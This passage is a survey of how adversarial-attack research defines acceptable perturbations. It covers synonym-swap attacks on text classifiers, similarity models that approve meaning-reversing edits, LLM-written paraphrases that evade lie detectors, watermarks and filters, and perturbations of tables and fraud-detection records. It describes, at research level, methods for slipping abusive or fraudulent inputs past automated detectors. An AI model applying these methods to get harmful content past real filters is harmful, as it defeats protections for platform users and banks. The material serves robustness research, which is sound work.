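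Adjusting $\epsilon$ can't make two attacks equivalent if they start from different sets of candidate replacements. TextFooler looks for replacements near the original word in a space of word vectors, while an attack called BAE uses a language model to predict which words would fit. Raina and Gales ranked film reviews and tweets by the smallest distance at which each attack could fool a model. The correlations between the two rankings were only 0.03 to 0.17, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a text that needs only a tiny change under one definition may need a large one under the other.

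Distance limits also aren't directly comparable between attacks. Raina and Gales called a text "attackable" if TextFooler could succeed within a distance of 0.15, but lowered the limit to 0.03 for BAE. TextFooler's distance covers individual words as well as whole texts, so its values are generally higher.

### One review through the checks

Another review in the same data reads "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". A BERT language model trained to classify reviews rated it negative with 83.9% confidence. After TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", the model rated it positive with 99.8% confidence.

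The edit scores well on overlap because it replaces only one word out of eight. It scores slightly worse on edit distance, since "hardly" and "just" share no letters and the change takes six edits. The result is grammatical, and a part-of-speech rule would allow the swap because both words are adverbs. A reader who saw only the new version might find "always watchable yet just memorable" a little awkward, because "yet" suggests a contrast, but she would probably attribute that to the reviewer's style.

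Whether the meaning stays the same depends on how "just memorable" is read. It can mean "only just memorable", which is close to the original and is presumably why the two words count as synonyms. On that reading, BERT made a mistake. But the phrase can also mean "simply memorable", which is praise. In that case BERT's new answer is defensible, and TextFooler has changed the review's meaning instead of exposing an error.

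TextFooler's thresholds allowed the swap. TFAdjusted uses the same search method with stricter limits and found no successful edit for this review, so those limits presumably excluded the swap. If so, they excluded it under both readings, because a similarity score doesn't indicate which one a reader will choose.

### Sentences that fool the similarity model

An attack that uses one model to check another can succeed in two ways. The model under attack may give the wrong answer to a faithful paraphrase, or the similarity model may approve a text whose meaning has changed. Morris writes the attack's goal as

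$$F(x) \neq F(x^{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x, x^{\text{adv}}) \geq \epsilon$$

where $S$ is the similarity model. He calls a text a first-order adversarial example if $S$ is right to approve it and $F$ gets it wrong. A second-order adversarial example is one that fools $S$, whatever $F$ does.

His clearest example comes from entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and the second says "Two men are sitting down". The model correctly answers that the second follows. When the second sentence is changed to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly answers "contradiction". Yet the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a widely used similarity model, gives the two versions of the second sentence a similarity of 0.93. An attack with a similarity threshold of 0.8 would wrongly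 accept the change and count the entailment model's correct answer as a failure.

Morris produced such sentences on purpose by replacing words with antonyms and keeping the results that the similarity model still rated as similar enough to the original. Morris used GPT-2 to screen out antonyms that didn't fit the sentence. One film review predicts that "young science fiction fans will stomp away in disgust", although the film may please those who love movies full of pop songs. Morris's ordinary attack changed "however" to "still" and "disgust" to "horror". This kept the meaning, with a USE similarity of 0.96, but changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The antonym attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the USE similarity was still 0.92.

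The antonym version also shows a weakness in the method. Morris assumes that swapping in enough antonyms changes a text's meaning, and requires at least three in his main experiments. But a film that displeases people who hate pop songs isn't far from one that pleases people who love them, so the first two changes partly cancel out. The review also remains negative, and the model still classifies it correctly, so the meaning has changed but the label hasn't, which is the reverse of what happens with "wherefore".

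To compare similarity models, Morris varied the threshold and plotted the number of ordinary successes against the number of antonym successes. His score, ACCS, is the area under this curve as a share of the largest possible area. A high score means the check accepts many edits that preserve meaning before it accepts ones that reverse it. He compared USE with BERTScore, which matches individual words in two texts using context-dependent vectors.

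USE scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and model, with values from 0.38 to 0.73, compared with 0.29 to 0.59 for BERTScore. Morris concludes that BERTScore is "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint. That seems too strong, since he sampled only 100 texts per dataset, and in one combination the scores were 0.383 and 0.382. BERTScore also did better than USE in a separate test on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Given a random true paraphrase and a random false one from that test, BERTScore scores the true one higher about 66% of the time and USE about 61%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so neither is reliable for judging small edits.

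Morris found ordinary successes more than twice as often as antonym successes at any given threshold, and took this as a sign that most published adversarial texts are first-order. The comparison is only weak evidence for that, because Morris counts every synonym edit that passes the similarity check as faithful, and it is doubtful whether edits like "smithereens" are. It also gives little evidence about attacks with looser checks than his.

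Morris observes that edit distance doesn't have this problem, because no attacker can make a program miscount letters. The count can still be a poor guide to what readers notice, but the error is predictable.

### Paraphrases from language models

Earlier attacks relied on synonym lists, which limited them to swapping one word at a time. Language models can rewrite a whole sentence fluently, which makes edit counts nearly useless. Recent work therefore defines an acceptable change mainly through instructions and scores.

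The simplest instruction is to keep the original meaning. *FLEX* (2025), which tests whether language models remain fair under pressure, uses GPT-3.5 to alter questions under this constraint in ways that may still confuse the tested model. GPT-3.5 adds typing errors, replaces an important word with a similar one, or paraphrases the sentence, so the benchmark uses both the visual and the semantic definition. Another prompt produces a question that makes the tested model choose between two biased options. Because the original question had no such restriction, the new one keeps its meaning only in a very loose sense.

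*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) places more requirements on the altered text. Language models paraphrase a statement up to ten times, with feedback after each attempt, to change the verdict of an automatic lie detector. The paraphrase must be grammatical, appear natural, and be at most 20 words longer than the original. It then goes through a validity check. The length limit is strict for a long statement, but it allows a 30-word statement to grow by two thirds, which leaves room for new claims.

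*PDA* (2026), a defence for models that handle both images and text, spells out what "same meaning" requires. It prompts a language model to paraphrase text without adding or removing facts, to preserve negation, comparisons, quantities, times and names, and to keep the original word when no good substitute exists. Under these rules, "now recommended" could not become "not recommended", and "two men" could not become "two women". The rules are more precise than a similarity threshold, and a person could check a paraphrase against them, but the model that writes the paraphrase may not follow them.

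Other researchers use a score to check similarity. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model writes the altered text and another rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. Texts that score below a threshold don't count as similar. The researchers call the threshold a "knob" that trades similarity against attack success, and they set it where they judge the balance to be best. The definition therefore depends partly on how well the attack performs, which makes the success rate hard to compare with others.

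*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests whether paraphrasing removes watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text from a particular language model. It compares the paraphrases with their originals using a version of BERTScore on which unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1. The paraphrases score 0.63, against a baseline of 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. This is good evidence that the paraphrases stay on the subject and follow the originals closely, which may be all a watermark test needs. It is weaker evidence that each paraphrase keeps the original's meaning, because one that dropped a single "not" would presumably also score far above 0.13.

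In fact-checking, changing a single detail of a claim, such as a date, may change the correct verdict. *AtomEval* (2026) therefore counts a change in the fact-checker's verdict as a success only if the rewritten claim meets a criterion for preserving the original. It also warns that language models' judgements of whether a rewrite is valid can be unstable.

The purpose of a text can matter more than its exact meaning. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a detector to find harmful instructions hidden in documents. A language model rewrites each instruction three times in each of seven styles, and every rewrite must preserve the goal of the attack. A polite request and an urgent warning can differ considerably in meaning and still lead to the same harmful action, so a strict similarity requirement would exclude rewrites that the detector needs to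 recognise.

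## Imperceptible in tables of names: same semantic class

Judging whether an edit preserves meaning is easier in an entity table than in a review, at least if only the kind of thing a column lists matters. A column of tennis players still lists tennis players after someone replaces Rafael Nadal with Roger Federer. In 2023 Koleva and colleagues used this idea of keeping the same semantic class to define imperceptibility for column type annotation, the task of assigning types to columns.

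### What the condition guarantees

*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) prompts a general language model in ordinary English to name a column's type, for example the type of a column that contains "Canada", "Brazil" and "Japan". Koleva and colleagues attacked an older kind of model, built specifically for tables.

Let $T$ be the original table, $T'$ the altered one and $j$ the column under attack. The condition is

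$$\forall e' \in T'_{[:,j]},\ \forall e \in T_{[:,j]}: \quad c(e') = c(e)$$

where $c(e)$ is the class of entity $e$. In words, every entity in the altered column must have the same class as every entity in the original one. The class that counts is the most specific one assigned to the column. If a column's types are Athlete and Person, each replacement has to be an athlete, and a novelist won't do.

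The main advantage of the same-class condition is that swaps cannot change a column's correct type. A column of athletes has the type Athlete, whichever athletes it contains. Synonym attacks on text do not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. The condition also requires no similarity threshold. Researchers need only a list of each entity's class, and two groups with the same list will always agree on whether a swap is allowed.

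The test is also reasonable, because new athletes turn professional every year and a model that recognises only the established ones has not really learned to identify a column of athletes.

The guarantee can fail when a column has two types and neither includes the other. Suppose a column lists politicians who have written novels, and its types are Politician and Author. An attacker who preserves only the class Politician could fill the column with politicians who never wrote a book, which would make the type Author wrong.

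### The attack on TURL

Koleva and colleagues tested the definition on TURL, a language model for tables, using WikiTables, a dataset of Wikipedia tables. The version they used reads only the names in the cells. The attack hides each name in turn and records how far TURL's scores for the correct types fall. It then replaces each of the names that matter most with the least similar entity of the same class.

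Attacks on text usually require a replacement to be similar to the original. Here the replacement only has to belong to the same semantic class, and the attack picks the most different member of that class it can find. It is therefore odd that Koleva and colleagues call these modifications "subtle".

They measured the damage with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's types that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct types that the model finds):

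$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A second experiment replaced column headers with synonyms and kept the names unchanged. It used a version of TURL that takes only the headers and other metadata as input. Each cell gives F1, then precision and recall.

| Share replaced | Names | Headers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.86 (90.54 / 87.23) | 90.24 (89.91 / 90.58) |
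| 20% | 83.4 (90.3 / 77.8) | 78.4 (81.1 / 76.0) |
| 40% | 72.0 (87.9 / 60.9) | 77.1 (80.7 / 73.8) |
| 60% | 55.3 (80.4 / 42.1) | 75.2 (79.1 / 72.2) |
| 80% | 39.9 (67.7 / 28.4) | 65.1 (71.4 / 60.4) |
| 100% | 26.5 (50.8 / 17.9) | 51.2 (60.4 / 44.4) |

When a fifth of the names are replaced, TURL's recall drops by more than nine points, while its precision barely changes. Most of its new errors at this level are correct types it no longer assigns, and it starts to assign many wrong types only when more names are replaced.

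This makes it hard to convert the F1 scores into a success rate, since an attack succeeds only if the model's old and new predictions have no type in common. If a prediction changes from "Athlete, Person" to "Person", recall falls but the attack fails. If the model now predicts no type at all, the attack succeeds, even though the model has predicted no incorrect type. Two attacks with the same F1 could therefore have very different success rates.

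The header experiment takes its synonyms from word embeddings in TextAttack, a software library for attacks on text, and doesn't require them to satisfy the same-class condition. Instead, it relies on the column's correct type staying the same because the names beneath the header haven't changed. But this version of TURL isn't given those names. If the software replaced "Pitcher" in a baseball table with "Jug", a person who saw only the headers would get the type wrong too. Some of the fall from 90.24 to 51.2 may come from replacements like this.

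### Names the model had already seen

At least part of the fall in the first experiment has another explanation, which is that many entities appear in both the training and test data of WikiTables. Among the five largest classes, the overlap is 61.0% for people, 62.2% for professional athletes, 62.6% for locations, 71.9% for organisations and 80.9% for sports teams. It is 100% for the last 15 types in the dataset.

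TURL's original score of 88.86 may therefore depend heavily on memorized names. A model that has learned "Rafael Nadal" as an athlete's name can label his column without understanding anything about athletes in general. Koleva and colleagues designed the attack because they had noticed this problem. In the results above, all the replacement names come from a filtered set that excludes anything in the training data. Replacing every name therefore puts the least similar athletes into the column and also removes every name that TURL has seen before.

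Choosing the least similar entity lowered F1 more than choosing one at random, with both the filtered set and the full test set, so the choice of replacement matters as well as its novelty. Choosing which cells to attack made less difference, adding only about 3% to the drop in F1. Still, the least similar names may also be the rarest, which TURL would have learned least about even without a filter.

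A model that fails on unfamiliar athletes is unreliable for users, whatever the explanation. But the explanation matters for the claim that small, hidden changes mislead the model. If most of the drop in performance comes from unfamiliar names, an unaltered table of newly signed players would cause much the same failure.

### One player, five classes

The class condition applies to a single column, but the facts in a table usually span several cells in a row. For example, a 2015 table with the columns Player, Team and Country might contain the row "Lionel Messi, Barcelona, Argentina". The attack replaces the player and leaves the other two cells unchanged. The allowed replacements depend on how finely the dataset divides its classes.

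| Most specific class available | A permitted replacement | The row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Marie Curie | False, and absurd to almost anyone |
| Athlete | Serena Williams | False, and obviously so to anyone who follows sport |
| Footballer | Harry Kane | False, and a football fan would know |
| Argentine footballer | Sergio Agüero | False, but many readers would have to check |
| Argentine footballer at Barcelona | Javier Mascherano | True |

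All five replacements meet the formal condition if the dataset has no finer classes than those on the left. An observer who compares the original and altered tables side by side can spot all five equally easily. An observer who sees only the altered table would easily spot the first replacement but have no reason to suspect the last.

Koleva and colleagues' dataset has broad types such as `people.person`, `location.location` and `sports.pro_athlete`. If `sports.pro_athlete` is the finest label available, a perturbation could replace every footballer in a column with a golfer, even when the next column lists football clubs. The column type would still be correct, but every row would be false.

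Finer classes would make the rows more plausible but leave fewer replacements. In the last row of the table, the attacker has only a handful of names, and for some players there would be none. If the search always finds the best option, an attacker with fewer options can't do more damage, so finer classes should make TURL look more robust. Koleva and colleagues used one set of classes throughout, so the size of this effect is unknown. The fall to 26.5 therefore depends on WikiTables' types as well as on TURL.

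Another remedy is to replace whole rows. "Harry Kane, Tottenham Hotspur, England" is a true row for 2015, and each cell has the same class as the one it replaces. This is like adjusting related numerical columns together in a feature record. The definition doesn't require it, although it would be a sensible addition.

Koleva and colleagues present the class condition as a way to make the change imperceptible to people, but they tested no human observers and have no evidence on how often a reader would notice a golfer in a football table. The truth of each row is arguably irrelevant to column type annotation, which is about the column. That is a good reason to think the change preserves the label, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody would notice the change.

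### When the answer is in a cell

The argument that the label is preserved also fails when the task changes. In table question answering, a model receives a table and a question such as "Which team did Messi play for?" If the attacker replaces Messi with Agüero, the column type stays the same, but the table no longer contains the answer.

Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024) used this effect on purpose in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*. One of their tables lists the venues of the Asian Games, and the question asks for the first. They replaced the answer in the table, "Bangkok, Thailand", with another place, "Beijing", and counted "Beijing" as the new correct answer. Their larger language models gave exactly the right answer to 36% of questions with the original tables, 21% after such swaps, and 14% when a meaningless string replaced the answer.

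A model that still answers "Bangkok" gives the historically correct answer, but the altered table no longer supports it. The model may be relying on memorized Wikipedia text instead of the table, since the larger models answered about 6% of the questions correctly without a table. The usual measure of attack success counts a changed answer as a success for the attack, but in this case the model should change its answer.

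Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on the question as well as the cell. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with pairs of edits. In one example, the question is who received the fewest votes. Olsson has 4 and Leslie has 15, so raising Leslie's total to 1,500 preserves the answer, while raising Olsson's to 361 changes it to Leslie. In another, the question is how many albums a table lists. Changing "Go West Young Man" to "Go East Young Man" leaves the count at two, even though the new album may not exist. The same edit would change the answer to a question about the album's title.

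Zhou and colleagues had annotators make these edits by hand, one or two cells at a time. Two people who had not been involved then answered a sample of 200 questions from the altered tables and matched the expected answers 92.5% and 93.5% of the time. Most of their mistakes were missing minus signs. So people can establish the correct answer to an edited table quite reliably, but somebody has to do it for each question, because a rule about semantic classes can't determine the answer.

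Zhao, Zhao and colleagues' *RobuT* (2023) contains 143,477 examples for table question answering, altered by changing headers, reordering rows and columns, adding and removing columns, and rewording questions. It doesn't include edits to the original cell values, because these might change the answer and would take annotators longer to check.

Changing a cell is less likely to change the correct model output in text-to-SQL. The model translates a question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and software then runs the query. If someone asks for Messi's team, the correct query is the same whether or not Messi is still in the table. A same-class swap therefore usually preserves the correct query but changes what it returns. Whether the swap preserves the label depends on whether researchers score the query or the returned answer.

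### Renamed and added columns

For text-to-SQL, column names matter more than the names in the cells because the query has to use them. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* (Pi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives rules for changing column names and introduces ADVETA, a benchmark built with those rules. The general requirement is that human experts still write correct queries after the change and that the table looks natural.

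A new column name has to mean the same as the old one in its table. It must be grammatical, sound natural to a native speaker, and suit the table's subject. In a table of students, "tallness" can replace "height" but "altitude" can't. "Racer-up" can't replace "runner-up", although a racer is a kind of runner.

The rules for added columns show why "same class" would be too loose for headers. Sales and profits are both sums of money that a company reports, so such a rule could let one replace the other. Pi and colleagues treat them as related but not equivalent. An attacker may add a profits column next to the sales column as a distraction, but may not rename sales as profits, because that would change what the original query means. Koleva and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing headers with synonyms instead of other headers of the same class.

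On average, renaming columns cut the accuracy of the text-to-SQL models by 53.1% of its original value, and adding columns cut it by 25.6%. SQLova, one of the models, fell from 81.6% to 27.2% after renaming. Annotators wrote the new names and a second person reviewed each one, which makes the names more trustworthy than synonyms from an embedding. They are still open to dispute. The main example replaces "citizenship" with "nationality", and a lawyer might object that a person can have one without the other.

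Effects were smaller on other benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also had people write synonyms for headers, such as "second place" for "runner-up". On questions about Wikipedia tables, these synonyms lowered the accuracy of TAPEX, a model trained for table questions, from 54.3% to 48.4%, and that of the language model GPT-3 from 41.7% to 39.9%. A question-answering model can use the cells to interpret an unfamiliar header, whereas a text-to-SQL model has to produce the exact new name. *Dr.Spider* (2023) applied 17 kinds of change to databases, questions and queries. Performance of even the most robust text-to-SQL model it tested fell by 14.0% overall and by 50.7% on the hardest kind, so the average loss over many edits can be far smaller than the loss from the worst one.

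### The same facts in a different order

An attacker can also avoid replacing anything. Moving rows and columns around leaves every name in the table and every row true, so it satisfies the same-class condition with no need for a list of classes. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, write such a change as

$$T' = P_r\, T\, P_c$$

where $P_r$ rearranges the rows, $P_c$ rearranges the columns, and the header row has to stay on top. A table with eight rows of data and eight columns has about 1.6 billion arrangements. None of them should affect the answer unless the question is about position, like "What is the last region listed?"

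Language models are sensitive to order because they read a table as one long line of text, so moving a column changes the sequence inside every row. Dong and colleagues compared random rearrangements with an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a harmful one. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are for questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Gradient attack |
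|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | Not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | Not possible |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The result for the single random order is the most striking, since no attacker chose that order. It is also much worse than earlier tests suggest. In *RobuT*, shuffling the rows lowered GPT-3's score only from 42.9% to 38.5%, and Bhandari and colleagues found that swapping columns lowered their larger models' scores by about one percentage point. Dong and colleagues shuffled rows and columns together, which they found more harmful than shuffling either alone. They also scored answers differently, using Gemini 2.5 as the judge, even for its own answers, although its scores agreed well with human ratings (rank correlation of about 0.85).

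Questions about position could account for some of the drop. Dong and colleagues removed 3.0% of the Wikipedia questions for this reason, while Zhou and colleagues removed about 10% of those from the same source for *FREB-TQA*. If the difference is all questions whose answers change with the order, it would explain about 7 of the 17 points that GPT-4o lost, leaving about 10. The column for the worst of 20 orders needs more caution, because if a model's answers vary from one run to the next, picking the worst of 20 would lower its score even without any rearrangement.

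Models can avoid this weakness. TableFormer, which was designed to rely less on order, scored 51.0% before Zhao and colleagues shuffled the rows and 50.9% afterward. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are also no longer the newest models, so their scores may overstate the problem in current ones.

Reordering is a better definition of imperceptibility than swapping names, because a reader who checks every fact will find nothing wrong. It can still be noticeable. Zhou and colleagues point out that most tables in these datasets have sorted rows, and a league table with the champions in sixth place would look strange, though the reader would still get the right answer from it.

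### Errors that readers can see and repair

An edit doesn't have to be hidden if the only requirement is that the correct answer stays the same. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) damaged tables in ways that a person can see and mentally undo, by replacing a 5 with the letter S, swapping decimal points and commas, or shifting a whole column down so that its values no longer lined up with their rows. After checks by a language model and by people, they had 506 questions with unchanged answers.

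Given the table as text and a tool for running code, GPT-5.4 answered 84.0% of questions correctly on undamaged tables and 65.0% on damaged ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 87.6% to 78.9%. A prompt that warned of possible errors raised the scores on damaged tables to 74.1% for GPT-5.4 and 84.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Shifted columns remained the hardest type of damage, and the best configuration answered 57.4% of those questions correctly.

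These edits are nearly the opposite of a same-class swap. A misaligned column looks wrong at a glance, but a careful reader can recover the original facts and answer. If Agüero replaces Messi in a row, many readers would notice nothing wrong, and they couldn't tell from the table alone who used to be there.

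## The case against requiring imperceptibility

All the definitions so far assume that the attacker has to hide the perturbation from somebody. Three groups of researchers have questioned this assumption, one mainly for images, one for text and one for tables. They accept that some attackers benefit from concealment, but object to requiring it without first asking what the attacker wants and who will look at the input.

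### Attackers with nothing to hide

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, but couldn't find a convincing one. They found many attackers with more freedom and sorted them by the inputs they can submit.

| What the attacker can submit | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found | |
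| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match | Viewers, who are on the attacker's side |
| Any input that looks real | A banned person in disguise | Security guards |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, or a working virus | The recipient, or nobody |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Nobody |

In the last three rows, the attacker doesn't have to start from a particular original. A spammer can write an advertisement from scratch, so limiting its distance from some earlier email would serve no purpose. The pirate in the second row does have an original, but he can crop the picture or add a wide border. His viewers will tolerate this as long as they can follow the fight.

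Gilmer and colleagues agree that subtlety often helps. An attacker can more easily deny a subtle change, and it may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change may still succeed with an obvious one. Researchers often justify work on small perturbations with the example of a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over is easier, works in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

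Hiding a perturbation can defeat its purpose when a person checks the model's answer. A criminal might imperceptibly alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. If a bank teller later looks at the image, she will see the smaller amount, and the bank will reverse the transaction. An ordinary forgery that also fools the teller could be more useful to the criminal.

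Training a model to resist small perturbations can also make it easier to attack in other ways. An attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a defence lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 95% to 90%, the attacker needs 10 attempts on average instead of 20. Gilmer and colleagues found that many published defences did lower accuracy. They also tested the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only background pixels that didn't touch the ink, the digits remained readable but the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

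Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the fixed bound in 2014, co-wrote the 2018 paper. According to that paper, he and his earlier co-authors meant the bound as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. He disagreed with his 2018 co-authors about how much a model's overall number of errors matters. He thought security depends more on whether attackers can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. Small perturbations often meet those conditions, since a single gradient step reliably fools most undefended models.

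### Getting a message past a filter

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument for text. Someone who posts abuse on a website wants to get it past an automatic filter and have readers understand it. It doesn't matter if readers notice a stray space in a swear word or some irrelevant words at the end. A synonym attack can do more harm to the message. One such attack in the paper changed "toaster" to "wassailer", which would baffle most readers.

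"Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?" argues that researchers require imperceptibility because they fail to separate four uses of adversarial texts: testing security, measuring how well models handle varied input, explaining models' decisions, and providing extra training data. The paper accepts that small changes matter for training data. For security, it ranks fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes, fluency and correct grammar.

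Zhang and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite position in 2019. They considered misspellings and broken syntax acceptable only in texts meant to strengthen a model, and unsuitable for attacking a real system, because people and grammar checkers easily spot such errors. The two groups seem to be thinking of different readers, someone who might stop the attack in Zhang and colleagues' case and the audience for the message in Chen and colleagues'.

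To imitate real attackers, Chen and colleagues wrote ROCKET, an attack that makes simple character edits and adds distracting words. It requires only the filter's decision to accept or reject a text. They compared it with several earlier attacks, including BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words and limits how much the text's meaning may change. ROCKET's figure comes first in each pair.

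| What the model detects | Success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 7.2% / 7.0% | 300 / 3,967 |
| Disinformation | 38.7% / 43.0% | 219 / 1,625 |
| Toxic language | 72.4% / 56.8% | 19 / 139 |
| Spam | 1.1% / 2.2% | 60 / 4,336 |
| Sensitive information | 84.5% / 90.3% | 21 / 141 |

ROCKET was more successful than BERT-Attack on two tasks and less successful on three, so giving up on imperceptibility didn't reliably get more texts past the detectors. BERT-Attack needed 7 to 72 times as many queries as ROCKET, but ROCKET's looser requirements may not be the only reason, since the two attacks also search in different ways.

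Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news get a better response if they are fluent and look natural. Text that readers find odd therefore works less well for spammers and fake news writers, even after it has passed the filter.

### What a change costs and what it earns

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso went furthest in replacing imperceptibility with cost. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, they imagine a fraud detector that uses only a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. They ask whether changing the amount from 200 to 201 dollars is imperceptible, and whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is. They also ask why a bank should worry only about a fraudster who changes the amount from 200 to 201 dollars and ignore one who changes it from 200 to 2,000.

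Their cost-bounded attacker has a budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for any record within it that changes the model's answer:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{1}[f(x') \neq y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in \mathcal{F}(x,y)$$

Here $c(x,x')$ is the cost of turning record $x$ into $x'$, and $\mathcal{F}(x,y)$ is the set of feasible records that the attacker can reach. The cost is zero only if nothing changes. It can differ between categories, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. In the experiments, the total is the sum of the costs for the individual columns:

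$$c(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x_i')$$

Their treatment of credit scores shows how far this can depart from distance. A borrower can pay someone with excellent credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs 10,000 dollars and moves the borrower's score halfway to the maximum of 1, which gives

$$c(x,x') = 10{,}000 \times \log_2 \frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

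A budget alone ignores the fact that some attacks are worth more than others. The utility-bounded attacker therefore goes ahead only if the gain $g$ exceeds the cost by at least a margin $\tau$:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

If the perturbation doesn't affect the gain, this is the same as requiring $c(x,x') \le g(x) - \tau$, so each record has its own budget. An attacker who only wants to break even would spend up to 200 dollars on a 200-dollar fraud and up to 2,000 on a 2,000-dollar one.

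Neither version requires the perturbation to preserve the true label. Kireev and colleagues consider such a requirement counterproductive for tables, because a feasible record that achieves the attacker's goal within budget is a threat whether or not it preserves the true label.

### Three datasets with prices

Kireev and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets. They based some of the prices on darknet markets and made up others for illustration.

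| Dataset | What the model predicts | Attacker's gain | Some costs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot, 3,400 accounts | Bot or human | Number of followers | Likes per tweet 0.025, replies 2 |
| IEEECIS, about 600,000 transactions | Fraudulent or not | Transaction amount | Device 0.10, email domain 0.20, card type 20 |
| HomeCredit, about 300,000 loan applicants | Repayment or default | Loan amount | Hour of application 0.10, phone 10, car ownership 100, education 1,000 |

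They attacked logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network for tables. On IEEECIS, attacks with a 10-dollar budget fooled the models on an average of 45.3% of the records they had classified correctly. Only three columns could change, and a new card type was too expensive, so these attacks can't have cost more than 30 cents each. With 30 dollars, the success rate was 56.6%. The paper reports 68.2% for an unlimited budget, which is hard to explain because 20.30 dollars already pays for every available change. Broader versions of the same search reached only 56.0% and 56.5% without a limit.

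The TwitterBot results show why the attacker's gain matters. With a budget of $1,000, the attack got 80.2% of accounts past the detector, but only 21.6% when it also had to break even. The 21.6% figure assumes that each follower is worth one dollar.

The average profit from a successful cost-bounded attack on IEEECIS ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. On HomeCredit it was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the attacker gained the whole loan.

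Kireev and colleagues then trained models to resist these attacks. Training against a fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers on HomeCredit, and some versions increased their profits, probably because such training protects small loans as carefully as large ones. Training with a separate budget for each record helped against both kinds of attacker. But when fraudsters could also change the transaction amount, making this training stricter didn't consistently improve protection. Kireev and colleagues suspect this is because the training assumed the fraudster's gain was fixed.

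Ignoring every column an attacker could change was a simpler defence on TwitterBot, where it lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. On HomeCredit, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not much better than guessing.

### A fraud worth 15 dollars

The less perceptible of two changes can cost more. Suppose a fraudster wants to make a 15-dollar payment with a stolen card, and either of two changes would get it past the detector. He can make his Android phone appear to be an iPhone, which costs 10 cents on Kireev and colleagues' list. Or he can use a stolen customer account that is 25 months old instead of 24, which in this invented case costs another 25 dollars. If the device is one-hot encoded and the account's age is measured on a scale of 0 to 120 months, the device change is the larger of the two by distance.

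| | Device: Android → iPhone | Account age: 24 → 25 months |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ distance | 1.41 | 0.008 |
| Would a reviewer who knows the old value notice? | Easily | Probably not |
| Cost | 0.10 dollars | 25 dollars |
| Profit on a 15-dollar fraud | 14.90 dollars | −10 dollars |
| Profit on a 2,000-dollar fraud | 1,999.90 dollars | 1,975 dollars |

An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.3 allows the change in age and forbids the change of device. A bank that trained its detector against changes within that limit would protect these small payments from an attack that loses the attacker money, but not from the one that makes a profit.

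### When somebody reviews the input

The table doesn't show what happens if a reviewer notices the new device. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) raises this objection in reply to Chen and colleagues. Some attacks fail if a person notices them. A fake review has to get past a filter, but it achieves nothing if readers dismiss it as obviously computer-generated. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince a recipient who may have learned in a security course to look for errors.

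These readers never see an original, so the attacker only has to avoid suspicion, as in the third row of Gilmer and colleagues' table. Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate how suspicious altered sentences seemed, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions to steer attacks towards less suspicious wording. A graded score like this is easier to weigh against other drawbacks than a yes-or-no requirement.

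Kireev and colleagues allow for this too. They suggest that an attacker could estimate the risk of detection and subtract the expected loss from the gain. One way to write this is

$$u(x') = (1 - p)\,g - p\,L - c(x,x')$$

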